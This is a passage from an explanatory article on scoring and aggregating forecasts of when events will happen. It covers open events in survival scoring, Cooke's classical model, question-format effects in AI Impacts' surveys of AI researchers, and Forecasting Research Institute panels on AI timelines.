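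*Countdown Regression* (2018) used an earlier version of this score and called it a proper scoring rule. That version stopped the integral for open events but not for events that had happened. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it is not proper. With a single checking date, placing probability further past that date can only add to the penalty, so a forecaster scores best by claiming that any event still open then will happen the next day.

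The test for an even spread of transforms can also include open events. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) explains that the checker splits each open event evenly over the part of the scale where its transform could still fall. In 2036, that is the part above 23% on the assessor's curve. Spreading her 77 open events over those 77 percentage points adds one event to each, so her histogram is flat. The colleague who expects waits twice as long had given only a 10% chance by 2036. The lowest tenth of his histogram contains 23 events instead of ten, which shows that the waits he expects are too long.

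### What the corrections assume and can't show

All these methods assume that the reason an event is still open has nothing to do with when it will happen. Jonkers and colleagues allow the two to be related, but only through differences between events that the checker knows about. Checking every event on the same date meets this condition. A platform violates it by deleting questions once the event starts to look unlikely, because this removes the events most likely to come late or never, and those that remain will seem to happen too early.

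If the organisers stop watching different events at different times, the checker may not know how much longer they would have watched an event that has already happened. The formula for the CRPS then needs an estimate of how long they usually keep watching, and this estimate must not come from the forecast being tested. If the questions have known starting dates and are all checked on the same date, c is known for each event and the simpler formulas apply.

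No correction makes it possible to test the curve after the checking date. Suppose another forecaster agrees with the assessor on every year up to 2036, but gives a 60% chance that the event will never happen. In 2036, the two will have identical scores on every measure described here. The flat right-hand side of the assessor's histogram isn't evidence of calibration after that date either, because the checker assumed an even spread when filling it in.

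In 2036, a checker can test the assessor's 10% year, 2031, but can test her median only as a claim that the event is more likely than not to come after 2036. Taggart and colleagues prove that a checker can score quantiles, and ranges between quantiles, fairly on a fixed date, provided the checker treats any later date as the checking date. They also show that the mean can't be scored fairly this way, because it depends on how long the late events will take.

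### Date questions on Metaculus

Track records for date questions are rare. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Dillon used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the outcome could become obvious. Seven of the events had happened, six of them earlier than predicted, and five of those six before the community's 25% quantile.

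These seven events seem to show that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow. Dillon recognised that early events were bound to be overrepresented, so he took all 41 questions and asked how likely the community had thought each event was to have happened by the time of his check:

| Community's probability by the time of the check | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
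| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

For the 11 questions in the top three rows, the community's forecasts implied at least 5.75 events on average, but only four had happened. So the forecasters may have expected events too early, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggest. The difference is small, and Dillon calls the evidence weak. According to comments on the site, one of the three events missing from the top row may have happened.

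As that doubtful case suggests, a question can also stay open just because nobody has closed it. The man who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Every method for open events assumes that the event has not happened, so a checker has to look into each one rather than rely on the platform's label.

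Dillon's 16 resolved questions about quantities don't have this problem, and they show overprecision. The outcome fell within the community's middle 50% range only twice, when about eight times would be expected. On yes-or-no questions, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that forecasters on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance of "yes". Lehmann's bias can't explain this, because counting early answers makes "yes" look more frequent. But the same analysis notes that few public forecasts are for more than a year ahead, so these records are weak evidence of how well calibrated forecasts are for dates in the 2040s.

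### Cooke's classical model

An organiser who needs a forecast now can't wait for experts to build up a track record. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, uses test questions instead. Before or alongside the real questions, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty others from their field, whose answers the analyst already knows or soon will. They usually give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did better on the test questions. Analysts have applied the model to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets.

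The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Let p be these expected shares, s the actual shares and N the number of test questions. The analyst calculates

misfit = 2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance. With 20 test questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a misfit of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. If an expert has five in each bin, their 90% ranges missed half the time, and they have a misfit of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

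The information score rewards concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst sets a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, with a margin of 10% on each side. If r is the share of this range that a bin takes up, the score is

information = sum of p ln(p/r)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the range for one date runs from 2026 to 2126. An expert with quantiles of 2029, 2046 and 2087 scores 0.40, and one with 2036, 2046 and 2060 scores 1.04.

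An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the well-calibrated expert above had an information score of 0.40 and the poorly calibrated one had 1.04, the first would receive about 1,700 times as much weight. Narrow ranges can't compensate for bad calibration, because information scores differ by small factors and calibration scores by factors of thousands. The analyst usually sets a threshold below which an expert gets no weight, chosen to maximize the weighted group's score on the test questions. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

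### Do the weights help?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early panels, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison judged the weights using the same questions and formula that had set them.

A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the questions and check them on the others. When Robert Clemen tried this on 14 panels, leaving out one question at a time, Cooke's weights beat equal weighting in nine, which could easily be luck. Two larger analyses by Lin and Cheng reached conflicting results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the weights. An expert who answered a question badly gains weight when the analyst removes that question, and so has more influence on the group's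 forecast for it. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weights beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 newer panels.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 panels with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of them. Calibration was slightly worse with Cooke's weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They scored higher overall because their combined distributions were much more concentrated. How much this result means depends on whether the product of calibration and information is the right measure, and Cooke chose that measure. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used the logarithmic score on the 45 early panels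 and found that a Bayesian method of combining experts did better than Cooke's weights on most occasions.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differ in skill. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. The experts' actual average calibration score was above the shuffled median in 42 of the 49 panels, which would almost never happen if the differences were luck. Some experts were consistently better than others across the questions, at least within one session.

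Identifying them with so few questions is much harder. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In a panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues set the experts' weights using 13 questions at a time. Eight experts received weight with at least one set of 13, and for seven of them, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the set.

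The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent. They often aren't, because analysts tend to ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. A global recession could push growth below every expert's median in every country, and a calibrated expert would seem to have made many mistakes because of one surprise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68% of them. It estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three real panels were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates varied with the assumptions.

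In the 45 early panels, 75% of experts had a calibration score below 0.05. If their test questions counted as only half as many, that share would fall to 53%, so most experts would still look miscalibrated. Correcting the scores did not improve the group's forecasts in Calleo's simulations. Dropping the threshold helped more. Cooke's weights then reduced the penalty on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When the threshold was kept, they gained little or nothing, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts.

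For dates, a test question could ask when some past invention first went on sale, or when an event expected in the next few months will happen. Neither kind of question shows whether an expert's ranges are wide enough for an event decades away, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely learn the true answers to their real questions. Adding more questions also helps less when their outcomes are correlated. Calleo calculates that if every pair of outcomes has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions with three quantiles each gives no more evidence about calibration than about 15 independent ones. A hundred milestones that all depend on the same funding and computer chips could be subject to that limit, even after all of them have happened.

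## Question format in surveys of AI researchers

A survey can test whether forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task are coherent, although nobody can yet check whether they are accurate. The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. It analysed answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest round. In *FAQ*, Grace describes the surveys as very similar, apart from a few added questions and, from 2023, invitations to authors at six publication venues instead of two.

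The design also tests the effect of question format. Half the respondents, chosen at random, get fixed-year questions, and the rest get fixed-probability questions. The two groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and their opinions may be unusual, but they should be equally unusual in both groups, so the comparison still holds unless one format made more people quit the survey.

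### The same events in two formats

Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The middle 70% runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile of respondents:

| Question | HLMI: median | HLMI: middle 70% | FAOL: median | FAOL: middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2–20 | 40 | 10–100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7–50 | 70 | 20–200 |
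| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15–100 | 100 | 35–500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0–50% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4–75% | 2% | 0–30% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10–95% | 10% | 0–60% |

The fixed-probability medians for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, the same as the imaginary assessor's answers. Her smooth curve gives 23% within 10 years, 49% within 20 and 82% within 40. The researchers who answered fixed-year questions gave 10%, 30% and 50% for those horizons. Changing the question format therefore had about the same effect as doubling every wait the assessor expects, which would give 10%, 23% and 49%.

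Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they fitted curves to everyone's answers and averaged them. The combined curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probability half and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-year half. If the survey had used only one format, readers would have seen one of these dates and not known about the other. The 17-year gap between the dates is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although even the later date implied a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022.

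Fixed-year answers are also more spread out. If the wait is twice as long at every probability, the 80% range is 10 to 100 years ahead instead of 5 to 50, so it covers 90 years instead of 45. The upper end is an extrapolation, since the HLMI questions stopped at 40 years. The range is no wider relative to the length of the wait, because its end is still ten times as far away as its start.

None of these curves has to match what any single researcher believes. Suppose three people name these waits for 10%, 50% and 90%:

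- 2, 20 and 200 years
- 5, 8 and 15 years
- 10, 30 and 50 years

The medians are 5, 20 and 50 years, but none of the three people gave that combination, and their expectations are very different. Comparing the formats one point at a time avoids this problem. In the fixed-probability half of the sample, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, so about half of these people thought HLMI was at least 50% likely within 20 years. If the other half had the same beliefs, its median probability of HLMI within 20 years should have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

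The gap was just as clear for a much more familiar event, machines becoming able to do the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents asked how likely this was by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so half of them put their 50% year in 2043 or later. But 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier. The first group's median probability for 2073 was 90%, while at least 85% of the second group named a year before 2073 for a 90% chance. By this measure, a respondent with a typical opinion in one group would have looked like an outlier in the other.

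The effect seems to occur even among people who know about AI. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in the 2016 survey and the preparations for it, fixed-year questions led to later forecasts from both AI researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and says it had not seen this bias elsewhere. The life expectancy experiments described earlier found the reverse. People who gave their chances of dying by certain ages implied an earlier death than people who named an age. An analyst therefore can't correct for format by assuming that one kind of question generally gives later dates.

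### Why fixed-year answers might be later

The surveys did not vary the possible causes of the effect one at a time, so every explanation is a conjecture. Still, the three events test each explanation in different ways, and some explanations fail.

Respondents may treat the years in the question as a hint, as people did with the bins for inflation. The fixed-year lists ran 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, or 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. If people favor answers near the middle of the list, their forecasts should be later for events they expect soon and earlier for events they expect in the distant future. This fits the retail salesperson, since most people in the fixed-probability half put their 50% year before 2043, the middle of the list. It doesn't fit HLMI, because the median wait there was already 20 years, the middle of the list, so the list shouldn't have shifted the forecasts. For FAOL, the median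 wait was 70 years, longer than any on the list, so the fixed-year forecasts should have been earlier. They were again later, giving a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years, compared with 20% on a smooth curve through the fixed-probability half's medians.

Some people may hesitate to type high probabilities, which would delay the upper part of a fixed-year curve, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. The difference for HLMI also starts at low probabilities, with 10% within ten years instead of the 23% that the other half's medians imply. A general preference for moderate numbers would have raised that 10% towards 50%. Saying that people reduce all their probabilities would only restate the result.

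Overprecision cannot by itself explain the difference between the HLMI medians in the two halves of the sample. People who name quantiles usually give ranges that are too narrow, which would make the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early in the fixed-probability half, but leave the 50% year roughly right. Instead, the fixed-probability half has both an earlier 10% year (5 years against 10) and an earlier 50% year (20 against 40).

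The answers about FAOL give overprecision a little more support. The waits of 40, 70 and 100 years are close together for such a speculative event. The last is only two and a half times the first, whereas for HLMI it is ten times. A smooth curve through the three waits gives 1% within 20 years and 20% within 50. The fixed-year half gave 2% and 10%, which is slightly higher early on and lower later, as it would be if the other half had named years too close to the median. But a difference between 1% and 2% is far too small to rely on, especially when many people answer in round numbers.

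LeBoeuf and Shafir's work on dates and durations suggests a better explanation. The fixed-probability questions ask *how many years* it will be until the event has a certain chance of having happened. People who count forward from today tend to stop too soon, which would shorten the waits for near and distant events alike. This would also explain why both researchers and online workers were affected, since neither group has much practice at counting to a 10% chance. Fixed-year respondents don't have to count because the question gives them the number of years. AI Impacts could test this by asking some of the fixed-probability half for calendar years. If their dates were later, counting would be at least part of the cause; otherwise, the explanation would have to lie in the probabilities.

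### Which half to believe

The surveys can't show which format gives more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues say they do not know, and they weight the two equally. That is reasonable without evidence either way, but it makes the published median depend on the choice of weights. Laboratory tests don't resolve the question, because fixed-value questions were slightly more accurate in one experiment and quantile questions were better at identifying skilled forecasters in another.

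The narrower milestones could eventually be used to test which half of the respondents forecast better. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry and building a payment-processing website, and the combined median for most of them was within ten years. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could make the comparison, as long as they also included the tasks that AI can't yet do.

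The comparison would be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could make an AI do it in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory may never choose to, so nobody may ever observe the date. Even a demonstration would show only that the task had become feasible at some earlier point. Second, the tasks depend on much of the same research. If AI progresses faster than most researchers expected, the half that gave earlier dates will be more accurate on nearly every task, but this wouldn't show that naming years is a better way to express a belief.

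### Tasks and occupations

The definition of the event affects forecasts even more than the question format does. HLMI covers every *task*, while FAOL covers every *occupation*. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption, and exclude cases in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation, so the probability of FAOL by any year should be at least as high as that of HLMI:

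F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t)

Respondents gave the opposite answer in every round. The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio, the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues:

| Survey | 50% year: HLMI | 50% year: FAOL | Wait: HLMI | Wait: FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 years | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 years | 74 years |

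The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL has shrunk from 104 years to 69 and then 56 as both waits have become shorter. The wait for FAOL has remained about four times as long as the wait for HLMI, so the smaller gap does not show that respondents have become more coherent.

The question format can't be the cause of the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), because the gap appears in both halves of the 2023 sample. In the half asked for years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the half asked for probabilities, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The survey also randomly assigned people to one of the two events, and 1,714 answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because each person was asked about only one event, nobody had to explain why machines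 would master every task decades before every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point out that, besides the difference in definition, only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war or an economic collapse can therefore include that risk only in a forecast for FAOL.

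The average answers show how much such fears would have to account for. In the fixed-year half, people gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years on average, and gave FAOL 12.3%. If disruption were the only difference, and a disruption always prevented the event, its probability d would have to satisfy

12.3% = (1 − d) × 34.7%

This makes d about 65%. A few respondents may be that pessimistic, but the average AI researcher is unlikely to think that a catastrophe will probably stop science within 20 years. The instruction may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

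The questions that came first may matter more. Before answering about FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. FAOL can't happen until machines can take over the last occupation, so this question draws attention to the case that determines the answer. People asked about HLMI got no such reminder. They may have imagined a typical task, or AI that is impressive in general, and overlooked the unusually hard tasks that "every task" includes. If so, the FAOL answers could be the more considered ones. They could also be too late, because someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may struggle to imagine machines ever doing it.

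Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience of testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last to become automatable give this idea limited support. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners and technical staff, many of whom do work with their hands, came third with 56. Most of the other common answers were in management or in the arts and media. If robots' difficulty with physical work were the main reason for the later dates given for occupations, respondents should have named builders and plumbers more often.

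People may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instructions. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world without human workers, and some respondents may remember the name better than the definition. But adoption would have to take a very long time to explain the answers, adding about 50 years to the median wait in the fixed-probability half. Several of these causes could be acting together. AI Impacts could separate them by asking one group about HLMI after the questions on occupations, and another about FAOL without those questions.

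The forecast the public hears depends on which event a journalist picks. *2022 ai expert survey results*, an announcement of the second survey, gave 37 years as the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI. It acknowledged in brackets that this figure was biased because it left out the FAOL answers, but few headlines have room for such a caveat.

### Do the researchers have a distribution at all?

Among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, the middle 70% gave answers ranging from 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. This spread may mean that AI researchers have thought about the question and disagree, as experts often do when evidence is scarce. It may also mean that most of them have no distribution in mind before the survey and form one from whatever the question makes them think of.

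Disagreement alone can't explain why two random halves of the sample differ by a factor of two, because random assignment should spread the optimists and sceptics about evenly between the formats. For the retail salesperson, the typical answer in one format was at the 85th percentile of answers in the other, so the effect is also large compared with the disagreement. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. They argue that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question alter the answers this much, even the aggregate answer to any one version is not an accurate guide.

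The respondents also don't seem to know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people to compare their view of HLMI's timing with a typical colleague's, 44% reported little disagreement and only 10% reported a lot. By most standards, someone who expects HLMI in 7 years disagrees a lot with someone who expects it in 50, and people who had often discussed the subject with colleagues would presumably have noticed.

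But the answers aren't arbitrary. The people asked about FAOL in 2023 also answered about retail salespeople, and their median probabilities of automation within 20 years were in the right order, at 50% for salespeople and 2% for all occupations. Respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. That difference would be unlikely if people were picking numbers at random, but it could as easily reflect a more optimistic way of answering as a considered view about AI.

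Changes in the forecasts over time are the most interesting evidence that they reflect real beliefs. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 37% and the wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 35%. By December 2024 they had fallen by another 25% and 20%. The waits shrank by similar proportions even though separate groups answered the two questions and gave dates decades apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents apparently revised their expectations similarly whichever event they were asked about. The change of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to have caused the first fall, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

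A shared change of mood could have done the same, even if no respondent had a probability distribution in mind. After a year of impressive products, a person might feel that everything to do with AI will come sooner, and cut a third off whatever number the question suggests. The results for narrower milestones partly support this explanation. From 2022 to 2023, the medians for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Many of the tasks were already forecast to be only a few years away, so a one-year change was not trivial. Even so, one might expect researchers who had based their HLMI forecasts on the steps leading to it to have revised their forecasts for those steps more.

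Asking the same people again would be a more direct test. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report resurveying, in 2019, researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. Three years without the event would alone move the imaginary assessor's median only about one year later. If the median of such a group shifted much more than that, they could have changed their minds about AI, or they could have forgotten their first answers and made up new ones.

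A combined forecast can't distinguish these possibilities, because it can stay the same while half the individuals move ten years in one direction and half in the other. The correlation between each person's first and second answers is more informative. Suppose that every answer consists of a settled view plus a random component that depends on the person's mood and the examples that come to mind that day. If nobody's settled view changes between the surveys, the correlation is

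r = variance of settled views / (variance of settled views + variance of the random component)

A correlation of 0.8 would mean that four-fifths of the variation between respondents was lasting disagreement. With a correlation of 0.2, most of the variation would come from the day they answered, and the middle 70% would be a poor measure of how much AI researchers disagree. The correlation should be calculated on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm of the wait, because a single answer of a million years would otherwise dominate it. Both surveys must also use the same format. A person who always counts years too cautiously would look consistent in a repeated fixed-probability survey, but would still contradict herself if the interviewer switched to fixed years.

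The evidence fits a position between the two views. Many researchers seem to have a rough sense of which milestones are harder and whether AI is moving faster than they thought, but not a definite probability for a year such as 2043. If that is right, changes between surveys with the same mix of questions are more informative than any of the dates. The shift in the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042 would then be better evidence that researchers now expect faster progress than that HLMI has a 50% chance of existing by 2042. But someone deciding when to replace an encryption system or start writing a book needs a probability for a specific date, and the surveys support such probabilities only weakly.

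AI Impacts could find out more by giving the same person both formats. Each participant has so far seen only one, to avoid confusion, so nobody has had to reconcile a 50% year of 2043 with a 30% chance by 2043. An interviewer could show respondents the contradiction and ask which answer they want to change. If most kept the answer from the same format, that would be a reason to prefer that format, or at least to think it comes closer to what they believe. If they chose something in between or changed their minds again a month later, there would be little reason to treat either answer as a belief they had held all along.

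## Panels on transformative AI

Researchers who study elicitation usually ask about things they can look up or will soon learn, such as the year of a president's first election or next month's temperature in Pittsburgh. These quantities are clearly defined, and luck averages out over hundreds of people and dozens of questions. Forecasts of transformative AI are harder to evaluate because it may be decades away or never come, and people disagree about what would count. Its arrival can also happen only once, so even the true date would be weak evidence about anyone's calibration.

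A panel can restore some of the missing conditions if its organiser asks the same people about the next year or two as well as about 2050, scores the near-term answers, and checks whether those scores help in judging the distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has set up two such panels. Both are new, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.

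### The tournament and the expert panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts working in teams on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI dates with the institute, the participants went through four stages of discussion. The incentives favoured accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Participants last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Few participants answered each AI question, and sometimes only five of them specialised in AI.

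The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who took part. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who took part. Reweighting the groups to match their shares of the invited experts made no meaningful difference to the results, though this can't correct for unmeasured traits.

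For events, panelists usually give the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates. For quantities, they give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and LEAP also awards accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

The organisers also show panelists current figures, which can help or mislead them. One question asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. It gave the current level as 2%, but a later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. A panelist who reached that figure by multiplying the current level by nine would have answered 37% with the newer number, but one who imagined the offices of 2030 might have given the same answer. We can't tell how much the error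 affected the forecasts without a second group that saw a different starting figure.

### Dates from experts and superforecasters

In the tournament, participants gave quantiles for the arrival of "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. These are the medians for each quantile:

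| Group | 5% year | 50% year | 95% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| Experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |

Measured from 2022, the superforecasters' predicted wait was 1.9 times as long as the experts' at the 5% quantile, 1.6 times at the median and 1.3 times at the 95% quantile. The groups therefore disagreed most, in relative terms, about the early years, where a decision to take precautions may depend on a few percentage points of probability.

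A separate fixed-year question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. By spring 2026, the order seems to have reversed. On LEAP, the superforecasters' median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The definitions of AGI differ too much to measure how far either group moved.

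After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey without teamwork or incentives for accuracy. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the economy just as deeply. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Linear interpolation between their tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 43% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2070. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because more people answered the later survey and its definition was more demanding.

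The same survey contains a clearer one. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world GDP in one year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, and asked for the chance of this by 2070. Another question asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, without mentioning AI:

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
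| Experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

A coherent person can't give the later deadline a lower probability, and if everyone had been coherent, the medians would have been too. Each group had the same number of respondents for both questions, so different samples probably don't explain the inconsistency. The name "transformative AI" may have made people think about powerful machines, while the question about growth may have reminded them how rarely the world economy grows by even 5%.

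LEAP repeats some questions with the same people, so it can also show how stable individual forecasts are. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists assigned probabilities to levels of technological impact for AI in 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Some individual forecasts changed much more, with 15% of participants moving up by more than a full level and 11% moving down by more than one. The correlation between participants' first and second answers would help show how much of this movement was a real change of mind.

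### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
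| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely results might be surprising together even if a single result with a 20% chance is not. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. However, they all depended on progress in language models. If they depended on it completely, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The superforecasters' record on AI therefore looks poor even on the most generous assumption, while the experts could have been moderately unlucky.

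The experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect more progress in their own field, not because they had better judgment. On climate technology, participants overestimated progress instead of underestimating it, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

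LEAP's forecasts of AI progress also turned out too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, before the end of 2026.

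However, the benchmark had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The leading models had previously solved one each, and three different problems in total. If each problem were an independent trial, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a score for any single model, but the question counts the best score of any model, and the chance that at least one gets lucky rises with the number of models tested.

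The forecasts from spring 2026 for the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success may also prove too low. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures this length, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's median was already too low. The experts' median will prove right only if the record grows by just 10% in almost eight months, a pace at which it would take nearly five years to double. But the deadline has not passed, and the published medians don't show how much probability panelists gave to higher values.

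A forecast on a similar question about mathematics may also have missed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as a failure a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Mathematicians need time to check a claimed solution to one of these famous open problems. Even if they confirm it, that would be only one case of a 5% event happening.

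The bias towards early events that Lehmann found on Metaculus is a reason to discount some of these misses. A forecast of the highest score by the end of the year can turn out too low in January, but can't turn out too high until December. The Olympiad question could resolve in 2025 only because AI succeeded early. The bias doesn't explain the misses on the three benchmarks in the tournament if those questions would have resolved by a fixed deadline whatever the scores were.

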